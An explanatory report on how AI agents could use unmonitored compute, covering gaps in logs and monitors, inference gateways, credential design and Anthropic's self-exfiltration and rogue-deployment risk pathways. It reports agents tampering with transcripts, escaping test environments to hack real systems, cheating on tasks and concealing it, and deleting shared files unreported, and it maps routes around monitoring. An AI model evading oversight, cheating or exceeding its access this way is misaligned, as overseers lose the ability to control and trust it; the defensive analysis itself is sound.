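# AI agents and unmonitored compute: how agents can act outside their oversight, and how far the gaps can be closed

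## How an agent is watched, and where the record can stop

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop. The model writes text requesting actions, ordinary software carries them out and returns the results, and the cycle repeats until the model stops requesting actions. Coding agents, which edit and test software this way, were among the first to enter everyday engineering work, and some of their tasks are now long. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote in its April 2026 alignment risk update that its staff often used the model Mythos Preview for tasks lasting an hour or a day. No person follows every step of such a task, so oversight rests mostly on records of model requests, tool use and network traffic, and on the people and software that check those records for signs of misconduct.

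Unmonitored compute is any machine or model service that an agent can use without leaving a record that its overseers review. If an agent has part of its work done there, a reviewer could read all the available logs without learning of it. Those logs come from the model's provider, the software that runs the agent, the host machine or cloud, and the network. Each source leaves something out, as a single coding task shows.

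### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to find out why a login test fails and to fix it. The request goes first to the harness, the ordinary software that calls the model in a loop, passes on its tool calls and keeps a log. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness puts together a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the developer's request, then sends it to a model, usually on a provider's servers. This step is a model call, or inference. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call, such as a request to run a command that prints the test file. If the reply is a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and calls the model again. One request from the developer can lead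 to hundreds of tool calls.

The provider can log every model call it serves. In Codex, each call resends the conversation so far, so OpenAI repeatedly receives the developer's request, the tool calls and their results, until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version. The harness receives the model's reasoning only as a summary and an encrypted block that OpenAI's servers can decrypt. OpenAI could therefore keep a fuller record of the reasoning than the developer has. It may not do so, because customers can choose zero data retention, in which case OpenAI stores their decryption key but none of their data.

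A provider also knows about the developer's machine only from tool results, which are whatever text the harness sends back. It cannot always tell which program is calling. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that, from the server's side, a request from the company's desktop agent Cowork looks the same as one from any other client. A provider logs only the calls made to its own service. Bolin writes that the address Codex sends its model calls to is a setting, and that any service with the same interface can replace OpenAI's.

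The harness log belongs to whoever runs the agent, typically the developer or an employer, and it comes closest to a full account of the task. What it leaves out is often routine. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), a business agent queries customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits an earlier email that a policy check blocked, the rewording, and the human approval of the second attempt. It is also hard to tell from such records who authorised an action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) surveyed 63 public artifacts about agents, including research papers, benchmarks and engineering notes, and 37 of them clearly described monitoring or traces. A reader of such material can learn that an agent called a service without learning who authorised the call or whether anyone checked the result.

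A harder limit is that the harness can miss what a tool does after it starts. If the model asks to run the project's test script, the harness logs one command, but the script may start a dozen other programs. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernel*, point out that checks in the harness can inspect a tool call's parameters but cannot control a child process, a program that the tool itself starts. The gap is wider for outside tools. Codex runs its own shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and addresses a program can reach. It does not sandbox tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, and Bolin notes that those tools have to enforce their own limits.

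Child processes do appear one level down, in the log kept by the host's operating system or, on a rented machine, by the cloud company. Such a log can list the programs that started, the files they opened and the connections they made, but not the reasons for any of it. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that sets out to tidy some code, reads planted instructions on a web page and inserts a backdoor instead. The harness log shows a successful script call and the host log shows a process writing to a file, but both entries would look much the same if the agent had tidied the code as intended.

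The tool, also named AgentSight, combines the two accounts. It captures the model traffic in readable form on the machine itself and records process and file activity from the kernel, the core of the operating system. It links each model reply to actions that follow within a fraction of a second, come from descendants of the agent's process, or repeat file names and commands from the reply. In one test, planted text led a coding agent to send a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and a second model that read the result flagged an attack. The tool slowed three coding tasks by 2.9% on average. A few case studies are weak evidence of how often the tool would catch such attacks, and it covers only machines where someone has installed it.

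Isolating an agent can also make it harder to monitor. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside the real one, and Anthropic reports that customers' security software cannot inspect what happens there. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards but cannot watch events live.

The network log comes from a firewall or proxy run by the organisation or its cloud company. It typically records the source, destination, time and size of each connection, but usually not the content, because most traffic is encrypted. The log is useful because it does not depend on the agent's own software. The same firewall or proxy can enforce egress control, meaning rules applied outside the agent on where its outgoing traffic may go. But a reviewer can learn little about what the agent did from the fact that a destination was permitted. Anthropic warns that when planted instructions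 have led an agent to send data out through an approved service, the log "just shows a successful, authorized API call". A model on the developer's own machine can also run without producing any network traffic.

### Watching and blocking

Overseers can use these observation points to watch or to block. To watch, they have a monitor, which may be a person but is more often another model, read the record during or after the act. To block, they set a rule that stops the act before it takes effect. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on checking agents while they run, separates software that reports an operation from software that holds the operation until a verdict arrives. Designers of a block must also decide whether an operation should go through (fail-open) or be stopped (fail-closed) when no verdict comes. Overseers cannot always stop what they observe, because a monitor may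 receive reports about a remote agent that its operators have no means of controlling.

Monitoring is practical to apply widely, though rarely to everything. In April 2026 Anthropic relied mainly on models that reviewed its internal agents' activity after the fact. One monitor, which read only the model's output, covered most internal users. It checked all reasoning-mode output from the most common harnesses and 5% of other such output that showed signs of tool use. A more thorough monitor, which also read prompts, sampled 25% of exchanges with consequential tool calls from the common harnesses and 0.2% of other internal traffic with signs of tool use. If each exchange is sampled independently, a run of ten exchanges escapes review by this second monitor about 6% of the time at the 25% rate and 98% of the time at the 0.2% rate. According to a review of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report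 on the blog ai.rud.is (2026), the cyber incidents that led the company to change its misalignment rating all happened in the traffic sampled at 0.2%.

Even when a monitor flags a case, a person may not see it. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 runs a week by hand. On two occasions, Mythos Preview accidentally deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both incidents, but neither reached a researcher through the review process, probably because a later filter focused on other kinds of risk.

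Coverage is the share of agent activity that reaches a monitor, and a high figure can mislead. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) calculates that if a monitor covers 99% of the ways an agent can affect the world, the chance that at least one of 100 independent actions falls outside it is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Real gaps are seldom independent and tend to follow categories of traffic, so one run may be fully monitored and another not monitored at all. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI, which had reported that less than 0.1% of its traffic went unmonitored. Its chain-of-thought monitors, which read an agent's written reasoning and actions, did not run on the cybersecurity tests from which its models broke out in July 2026. The models compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

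Anthropic acknowledged in its April update that after-the-fact monitoring does not suit irreversible actions. Those need to be blocked before they run, but blocking can also fail. People who must approve every action stop paying attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted roughly 93% of permission prompts. An automatic classifier now handles many of these approvals, but it catches only about 83% of overeager actions before they run. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another classifier, which Anthropic built after models under test had gained access to real computer systems. When this classifier detects an attempt to escape the test environment, or unexpected internet access, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

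A fixed limit on what an agent can reach needs no such judgement, but it works only on the routes where someone has put it. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) recommends that agent developers adopt complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked. For tests of agents, *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends using both monitoring and blocking, but through separate systems. The monitor collects evidence through a one-way channel, so the agent receives no feedback from which it might learn to behave differently under observation. Other controls stop an unsafe run without waiting for the agent to respond.

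### Three kinds of unmonitored compute

Whether compute counts as unmonitored depends on who reviews the record. A rented server may have excellent logs, but if only the rental company reads them, the people responsible for the agent have no oversight of what it does there. Use of unmonitored compute can be as small as a single stray model call, so it is a broader category than a rogue deployment. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, defines a rogue deployment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

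The clearest case is another company's model API, the interface through which programs call a hosted model. The project with the failing login test might already have a key to a second provider's model, because the finished product uses that model to answer customers' questions. If the agent sends the code there for a second opinion, that provider may log the exchange, but the agent's overseers do not read its logs. Their own harness log may contain only the command that made the connection.

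A model run locally leaves less of a record than one run by a provider, because no provider holds a copy of the prompts or answers. Anyone with enough hardware can download and run an open-weight model, one whose parameters are publicly available. On the developer's workstation, such a model might appear in the harness log as a command that starts a program and in the host log as a busy process.

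Work can also go unrecorded on a company's own systems, through unlogged tools or through sub-agents, which an agent starts to do part of its task. ai.rud.is describes a case from Anthropic's August report in which an employee gave an agent a loosely defined task on a company computing cluster that held highly sensitive material. Neither logging nor automated review covered the employee's AI use. Following outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and jobs were deleted.

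### Accidental gaps and gaps that agents seek

Many of the documented gaps come from human error and need not involve any intent by the agent. A METR researcher who spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 found, as Charnock and colleagues recount, that it missed sub-agent calls entirely and did not cover traffic from outside Claude Code. After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the safety group Redwood Research estimated that about 10% of agent activity was missing from the transcripts because the agents' working environments had reset or their runs had ended early. The same investigation also found that agents had deliberately interfered with the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts reviewed, using methods that made the recorded tool calls differ from the real ones.

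A gap in monitoring is more dangerous if the agent aims for it. If misconduct is spread evenly over an agent's activity, a monitor with 99% coverage fails to receive about 1% of it. An agent that knows where the uncovered 1% lies can put all of its misconduct there. Anthropic judged in April that its own gaps were closer to the first, less dangerous case. It accepted that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of them, but Mythos Preview had not named them when asked to guess the system's main weaknesses. Anthropic therefore treated the missing coverage roughly as a fixed loss of accuracy. That reasoning relies on the model having answered honestly, and it holds only while models don't know the details of the gaps.

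The same fix often works for both accidental and deliberate gaps. In August Anthropic said that it had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, and that it was building controls on internal inference to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. A control that refuses such model calls would stop an employee's outdated script, whether the employee ran it by accident or an agent tried to start it on purpose. Similarly, if the harness immediately copies each log entry to storage that the agent cannot alter, the record survives a reset and the agent cannot edit it later. Detecting entries that were false from the start requires comparing them with the host log, which the operating system writes independently.

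A repair has to cover more routes when an agent is looking for a gap than when an employee takes a wrong route by mistake. An employee who is refused will usually ask for access, so closing that route may be enough. The agent can try another route, which its overseers then have to find and close too.

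## The threat model: what an agent would gain from unmonitored compute

Most tasks give an agent little reason to use a gap in its oversight. An agent fixing a login test already has a capable model, and a second, unlogged one would not make the test much easier to fix. Unmonitored compute becomes attractive when it offers something the logged session does not: reasoning that no monitor reads, help from a model with different safeguards, more working capacity, or activity that continues after the session ends. Each gain has its own requirements, and overseers can sometimes prevent a gain by removing just one of them.

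### What an agent could gain

Chain-of-thought monitoring works because current models have trouble carrying out a complicated plan without writing it down. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) judged it likely that a model trying to copy itself to an outside server "would need to make this obvious in its extended thinking text". If a second model did the planning and nobody recorded its text, the agent's own text might contain only a request and an answer. Anthropic tests its models for opaque reasoning and secret keeping, but an agent with outside help could get by with less of either ability. It would need a key to another provider's service or a model on a machine it can use, and a way to send the question and receive the answer without the harness logging either.

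A different model may also agree to things the agent's own model refuses. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assessed a version of Claude Opus with reduced refusals, which the company uses for safety testing. The model refused almost nothing and judged harmful behaviour by other models more leniently. It also cooperated significantly more when its instructions described it as having already copied itself out of the company. Anthropic does not generally give such models work they could sabotage. An ordinary second model would be less useful to a misbehaving agent, because it might refuse too. Anthropic expects that even an escaped copy of Claude would cooperate only after a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its training) or a similar trigger.

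A more mundane reason for an agent to seek unmonitored compute is extra capacity. Agents run into rate limits and missing permissions, and Anthropic considers it "at least somewhat plausible" that a model would get around them by starting a rogue internal deployment, a model running inside the company without authorisation or the usual safeguards. To gain much capacity this way, an agent needs a steady supply of chips or a large allowance of model calls. Outside the company, it also needs money. In February, Anthropic saw a substantial risk that an escaped model would shut down because it ran out of funds or hit technical errors.

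Overseers usually stop an agent by ending its session, but that doesn't stop a copy running somewhere else. For its work to continue after the session ends, the agent needs a process that keeps running or restarts, credentials that stay valid, and a machine that nobody wipes or switches off.

### How removing one link can break the chain

Suppose the agent with the failing login test reaches its limit on model calls and could finish sooner with a model whose calls its employer does not log. The agent needs a working key and a permitted network route to the provider, which supplies the hardware. For the work to continue overnight, some process has to keep running after the session ends. The result also has to be useful, which here means that somebody merges the repaired code.

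A plan that needs all of these steps is at most as likely to succeed as its least likely step. If the agent has a 1% chance of finding a usable key, the plan has at most a 1% chance of success, however open the network is. The employer could therefore focus on whichever step is easiest to control. It could issue keys that work only for the finished product, block the provider's address, or delete the agent's working environment when the session ends.

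The 1% limit applies only to routes that need the key. An open-weight model already on the workstation needs neither a key nor a network connection, so the employer would have to control what the machine can run. Deleting the environment prevents overnight work but not a single quick query to a model. Reviewing every code change before merging it covers more routes, because the review applies whichever model wrote the code. But review comes too late if the request itself does the harm, for example by sending confidential code to an outside provider.

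### Two pathways in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has published the most detailed assessments of how such a chain might run inside an AI company. Two pathways in its risk reports depend directly on unmonitored compute.

In the first, self-exfiltration and autonomous operation, a model copies its weights, or parameters, to an outside server. It sets up the software to run there, then buys or steals more compute and keeps running without safeguards. Anthropic expects the copying to take considerable planning and involve several highly suspicious actions. Keeping the operation going undetected would require sustained, complex work, probably near or beyond the limits of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in April. Even a copy that never ran on its own could do harm, because criminals might steal the weights from a poorly protected server.

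The other pathway is a persistent rogue internal deployment, in which the model's weights never leave the company. The model starts either an instance of itself on the company's chips or a client with specially privileged access to the company's API, and keeps it running unmonitored for a sustained period. The model could then use this deployment for other harmful work, such as tampering with safety research.

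Anthropic rates each safeguard against a pathway as strong, moderate or weak. It did not rate any safeguard against these two pathways as strong in either report.

| Safeguard | February 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6) | April 2026 (Mythos Preview) |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-exfiltration** | | |
| Model unlikely to try | Moderate | Moderate |
| Monitoring of internal use | Moderate | Weak |
| Limited harm even if it succeeds | Moderate | Moderate |
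| Security on the weights | Weak | Weak, now grouped with other blocking and monitoring |
| Difficulty of funding itself | Weak | Not listed |
| **Rogue internal deployment** | | |
| Model unlikely to try | Moderate | Weak |
| Model unlikely to use the deployment for harm | Not listed | Moderate |
| Monitoring and related safeguards | Weak | Weak |
| Staff noticing unusual use of compute | Weak | Weak |

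The changes reflect a more capable model. In February, Anthropic thought that a model trying to escape would probably fail visibly much more often than it succeeded. By April, it said only that the model would not necessarily succeed on its first attempt. Anthropic could also no longer rely as heavily on the model not starting a rogue deployment, so its argument shifted to what the model would do after starting one. It had no evidence that Mythos Preview would use such a deployment for lasting harm.

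Anthropic argues that even a successful escape would do limited harm. The blogger thezvi calls this reasoning hand-wavy in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report. The August report also covered Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Anthropic's released ones, and thezvi sees no reason to presume that its escape would be anything other than quite bad. A claim of limited harm depends on what a model can do today, so Anthropic would have to argue it again for each stronger model.

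### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic gives an overall rating for the risk that misaligned actions by its models lead to catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated it "very low, but not fully negligible" in October 2025, and the February 2026 rating was almost the same, "very low but not negligible". In April the rating became "very low, but higher than for previous models", even though Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned released model so far. Anthropic said that greater capability had raised the risk more than better behaviour had lowered it. In June it corrected a summary for its next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, that had mistakenly given the risk as "low" instead of "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low".

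Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the change to recent cybersecurity incidents. According to thezvi, Anthropic still thought its individual arguments supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain of them. The two explanations are compatible, since incidents a company did not foresee are a good reason to trust its arguments less.

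In those arguments, Anthropic breaks risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm expected if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Unmonitored compute mostly affects the third. For harms that staff could reverse, Anthropic reasons that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that many would happen where monitors could see them, that monitors would catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem. An agent that can work on unmonitored compute undermines the second step, and the later steps depend on that one. Anthropic treats self-exfiltration and rogue deployment as the most likely routes to irreversible harm, and argues separately that it would probably catch and contain them.

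thezvi doubts that Anthropic would notice. During one evaluation, its models had unintended open access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a retrospective review, prompted by events at OpenAI. That is strong evidence against assuming that staff will notice a gap promptly, though it concerns a test environment and not the systems where employees use agents.

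The ratings are also hard to compare over time. The February assessment covered eight pathways, including the use of Claude by governments and other AI companies, while the April one covered six and was limited to use within Anthropic. The August threat model excludes honest mistakes. Citing the researcher Nate Soares, thezvi notes that an agent that is careless about starting sub-agents could cause a dangerous situation without counting as misaligned, so a low misalignment rating is weak evidence against accidental gaps in oversight.

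### Shortcuts and motives

A gap in oversight matters less if agents are rarely inclined to escape it. Most of the evidence on their inclinations comes from tests of reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task by taking a shortcut that defeats its purpose. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol had the lowest rates, at 0.8% and 1.1%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The highest rates were 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8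 Flash and 50.9% for Grok 4.7.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes scenarios that span 11 environments. Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. This matters for oversight because the agent put finishing the task ahead of other people's claims on a shared system.

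The rates do not measure how often an agent would seek unmonitored compute, or whether it would behave differently if it thought nobody was watching. They count trivial shortcuts the same as serious breaches, and they depend heavily on the task. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions involved cheating. Stricter instructions reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

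Other agents' behaviour also affects whether an agent cheats. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A low cheating rate among single agents is therefore a poor guide to how often agents will cheat when one agent has divided a task among many others.

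Many researchers think that agents in the known cases were taking shortcuts to finish a task, not trying to escape. Anthropic's evidence mostly supports this. While training Mythos Preview, the company saw the model seek more access when something blocked it, but found no clear case of deceptive or highly surprising behaviour that was unrelated to the task. Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the incidents in which its models attacked real systems during security exercises: the models were trying to solve the exercise throughout. OpenAI's agents were also looking for answers to a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Public complaints are consistent with this view. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified user reports, of which a classifier labelled 43.4% as overeagerness and 6.6% as unauthorised access.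 But users can only report what they notice, so such a collection would contain few cases of successful concealment.

But an agent taking a shortcut could expose its weights or run outside monitoring just as fully as one that wanted to escape. Anthropic thinks a self-exfiltration attempt would most likely be an especially egregious way around an obstacle, perhaps during a long task for which an outside deployment would be useful. It also considers it possible, though unlikely, that a model would set up a rogue deployment outside monitoring to avoid a permissions limit.

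The security exercises show that a harmless goal gives little protection. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it plainer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions.

Motive matters more for what an agent does after it crosses the boundary. An agent that escapes only to finish a task has no obvious reason to keep an outside copy running afterward, and Anthropic does not expect Mythos Preview to hide a reckless escape. Overseers should not rely on such openness, because an agent can evidently take a shortcut for an ordinary reason and then conceal it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found all five models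 it tested had cheated on cyber tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

It is less settled how far cheating predicts worse behaviour. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that such cheating is a warning about settings with higher stakes. An August study by Anthropic gives this view some support. According to InternetUA, models that learned to cheat during training went on to show more serious misalignment. A high rate of cheating is therefore worrying, but a model with a low rate could still behave badly in rare circumstances that no test includes.

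The evidence is weaker still when a model recognises that it is being tested. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be under test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests. It did so most often in scenarios about shutdown and high autonomy, where its motives matter most. Anthropic nevertheless concluded, with moderate confidence, that the model had no unknown tendencies that would raise the risk. Redwood Research points out that this conclusion assumes the assessment would probably have exposed a model with consistent hidden goals. For now, the case that agents do not want to escape is reasonable but not strong enough to justify leaving a known gap open.

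### A few calls or a lasting deployment

The amount of compute affects both the harm an agent could do and the chance of catching it. A few unrecorded calls are enough to get a plan or code that the agent's own model would refuse to write, but running hundreds of copies or keeping an operation going for months takes more. Anthropic expects staff to spot unwanted use of its chips because chips are scarce and many people's work involves them. Fewer employees would notice even a high volume of privileged API traffic, so staff are unlikely to notice ten calls.

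A long-running deployment risks discovery every day. Even a 1% daily chance of discovery, independent from day to day, adds up to about 60% over 90 days. A deployment in a complete blind spot might go undetected for all 90 days, but it would still have to survive safeguards added after it began. Anthropic also doubts that Mythos Preview could stay coherent and covert for several months.

Anthropic therefore treats the two cases separately. It counts rogue deployments that last less than a few days under another pathway, the targeted undermining of safety research. It expects to reverse most of the harm from that pathway if it catches the problem reasonably quickly. Its published arguments have been strongest against the larger threat from the start. The main text of its pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) offers strong reassurance about harms that require long, reliable and undetected work, and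 less about other harms. Small, brief uses of unmonitored compute fall mostly in the second group.

A model needs outside compute only briefly to copy its weights there, and ending the session afterwards does not recover the copy. Overseers therefore have to prevent the copying. They can also look for large deployments by searching for unexplained chips and spending, though the amount of hardware involved depends on the size of the model.

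## Calls to other model APIs, and the gateways that control them

An agent can use another company's model without any hardware of its own. It needs the address of the provider's API, a credential that the provider accepts, and a network path to that address. Providers publish their addresses, so overseers have to control the credential and the path.

In the login-test project, the agent may already have all three, because the finished product uses a second provider's model. The address is in the code, the key is probably in a settings file, and the developer's machine can reach the provider so that the developer can test the feature.

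### Who sees the call

The second provider receives the full text of the request and the credential, which identifies the account to bill. It does not receive the developer's original instruction or the steps that led the agent to make the request. It also cannot reliably tell whether the request came from a developer, the finished product or an agent. Requests usually include fields naming the program that sent them, but a client can write anything in those fields, and Anthropic advises against treating them as proof.

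How much an agent's operator can see depends on how closely the proxy inspects the agent's traffic. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes two levels of inspection in OpenShell, the company's software for running agents in sandboxes. At the simpler level, the proxy checks the destination, port and calling program, then passes the data along unread. At the more detailed level, it also reads each web request's method and path. That is enough to tell a model call from a file download, but the operator would have to store the request body to learn what the agent asked.

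Some model calls never cross the operator's network. For example, OpenAI's Agents API can connect to a remote tool server directly from OpenAI's service. If that server uses a model to do its work, the operator might see the tool's answer in the transcript, but the operator's network traffic won't include the model call. This is a transitive path, a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service.

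### A model call through a gateway

An inference gateway is a service that all permitted model calls must pass through, and that checks and logs them. Anthropic includes one with Claude Code, called the Claude apps gateway, and describes a gateway as a proxy that an organisation runs between Claude Code and a model provider.

The gateway first has to identify who is calling. Anthropic's gateway has developers sign in through their company's identity system and gives them a token that lasts an hour by default. The token identifies the developer who signed in but not the program making the request, so the gateway can't distinguish a developer's own request from an agent's. An organisation that wants to tell them apart has to give its agents separate identities.

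Sign-in also requires a person with a browser, so Anthropic tells customers to connect automated build jobs directly to the provider. Nobody is likely to be watching an agent that runs in such a job, and the gateway doesn't record its calls, so the organisation needs another way to log them.

Next, the gateway checks which model the caller is requesting. Anthropic's gateway rejects any request for a model that the developer's group isn't allowed to use. The gateway should also check which extra features the request turns on, such as web search, because the provider may run them on its own machines.

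A commercial gateway may not log enough for overseers. Anthropic's gateway does not store prompts or answers. By default, it passes on the developer's identity, the model, the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) and the response time. A reviewer could learn from this record that an agent made 400 calls overnight, but not what it asked for. Customers can turn on fuller logs, which may include commands and file paths. A monitor meant to catch an agent planning misconduct with a second model needs the text of the prompts and answers, so the gateway or something else on the route has to save it. That log will contain any confidential code and passwords that people put in their prompts, so it must be protected too.

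The gateway then adds the provider's credential and forwards the request. InfoQ (2026) reports that the version for Amazon's cloud can switch to another region or account and can cap spending by the day, week or month. Once a user or group reaches its cap, the gateway blocks further requests. Anthropic explains that the cap fails open by default, so if the gateway's database goes down, requests continue without a spending check unless an administrator has chosen the stricter setting.

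Finally, the gateway returns the answer, often piece by piece as the model writes it. A monitor that must approve the whole answer before the agent receives any of it delays the response. Checking the answer after it has been delivered avoids this delay, but the monitor can then no longer keep it from the agent.

None of these steps helps if the agent can bypass the gateway. Anthropic acknowledges that a developer with another credential can still call the provider directly, because its gateway does not block other routes to a model. To prevent this, the organisation has to block every machine except the gateway from reaching the provider's address.

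### OpenShell's local address

OpenShell combines a gateway with a sandbox whose only network route leads to a proxy. The proxy refuses any destination that the operator has not listed. For model calls, NVIDIA's *Inference Routing* describes a special address, `inference.local`, that exists only inside the sandbox. Suppose a test script in the login project calls a model there:

1. The script sends its request with a dummy key and any model name it likes.
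2. OpenShell's router checks the path of the request. If the operator has configured an Anthropic-style service, the router accepts only the path for sending messages. For an OpenAI-style service, it accepts three ways of generating text and a request for the list of models. It denies everything else.
3. The router removes the script's key and discards all but a few approved headers, the labelled fields that accompany a web request.
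4. It replaces the model name with the one the operator chose and adds the real credential.
5. It forwards the request and returns the answer, with a default time limit of 60 seconds.

The script cannot call a different model or use its own key on this route. The operator can change the model or replace a compromised credential in about five seconds without restarting the sandbox.

Any code in the sandbox can use the address, including a child process that the harness did not log. The proxy handles these calls before it applies its general rules on which program may contact which destination. This would be a small problem if OpenShell kept the text of every call, but NVIDIA's guide to the route describes no storage of prompts or answers, and no check on the tools that a request asks the provider to run. The router also lets through the header that turns on Anthropic's beta features. An operator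 who needs these controls would have to add them behind the router.

A model reached through a local address may run on the same machine, at Anthropic or at another company. Ollama, a program for running models locally, can also pass requests to cloud-hosted models, so the operator has to check where a service at a local address sends requests.

Calls made directly to a provider fall under the sandbox's ordinary network rules. NVIDIA advises operators never to list model providers in those rules, because an agent could then use a stolen or hardcoded key. Where the proxy inspects individual requests, it defaults to audit mode, which logs violations but lets them through. NVIDIA recommends starting in this mode so that operators can find mistakes in their rules before those rules block real work, but violations will keep getting through until the operator switches to enforcement.

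All this is NVIDIA's account of its own product, and some of its statements are more cautious than others. In *What is the best way to prevent any AI agent traffic* (2026), NVIDIA promises that no outbound connection can occur unless it matches a declared rule. But in a setup guide, it tells developers that OpenShell "reduces risk through isolation but cannot eliminate all risk", which is a better basis for a security plan. Operators can test part of the promise by trying to reach a forbidden provider from inside a sandbox.

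### Why the agent should not hold the key

A provider's key works for any program that can read it, from any machine that can reach the provider, until someone revokes it. If the login-test agent holds the key, a script or sub-agent it starts can call the provider without going through the gateway. A gateway token is much less useful to a misbehaving agent because it works only at the gateway, which limits the choice of models and records the call.

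He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Execution Broker*, make a similar argument about agents that change cloud infrastructure. In their design, the agent proposes a change and a separate system certifies it. A broker then compares the request with the certificate and the current state of the infrastructure. If everything matches, the broker creates a short-lived credential for that one operation and uses it to make the change. In one example, an agent has approval to open a firewall port, but someone shuts down that part of the network before the change happens, so the broker refuses. An agent with its own permanent credential could make changes without going through certification or the broker.

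The guarantee depends on the infrastructure rejecting changes from anyone but the broker. A company can arrange that on its own cloud account, but a public model service accepts keys from all its customers, so an employee's personal key would work as well as the company's. Allowing the provider's address therefore lets an agent use any account there for which it has a key, and Anthropic warns that a command can send data to an outside account through a shared address of this kind. The company still needs to control the network even if it keeps its own key from the agent.

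Agents also need credentials for other services, such as code hosting. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains how OpenShell avoids giving agents the real keys. The agent's environment contains a placeholder for each key, and the proxy substitutes the real key as a request leaves the sandbox. The proxy does this only if the network policy permits the destination and the key is valid for that destination. If an agent sends the placeholder for a GitHub key to some other permitted site, the proxy rejects the request and raises a security alert. It also rejects unknown or outdated placeholders. The substitution works only for web traffic that the proxy can read.

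Even short-lived credentials can keep working after an overseer wants to stop an agent. Anthropic's gateway cannot cancel a single session. When a company disables a developer's account, the session can continue until the token expires, up to an hour later by default. An administrator can end every session at once by replacing the secret that signs the tokens, but that interrupts everyone. To stop one agent immediately, the overseer would do better to cut its network access or shut down its sandbox.

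A gateway also concentrates risk. The machine that runs Anthropic's gateway holds the provider's credential and can push settings to every connected developer's computer. Anthropic excludes a compromise of that machine from its threat model and leaves the customer to secure it. Agents should have no access to the machine or its configuration, because an agent that could edit the gateway's rules could remove them.

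### When the permitted service goes further

Even if every call passes through the gateway, a permitted model service can do things that the company's network would not allow. It may search the web, fetch a file, run code or contact another company's tool server, while the company sees only its usual connection to the provider. Anthropic says that in its Claude Desktop application, the customer's list of allowed destinations does not apply when the provider runs a web search.

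Information can leave by the same route. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safse when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a web address can carry data and that websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. Remote tool servers are riskier because they receive whatever the model sends them. OpenAI warns that a malicious server can extract sensitive data from anything in the model's context (all the text it is working with). A tool server could also pass the work to another model that neither the company nor its provider has approved.

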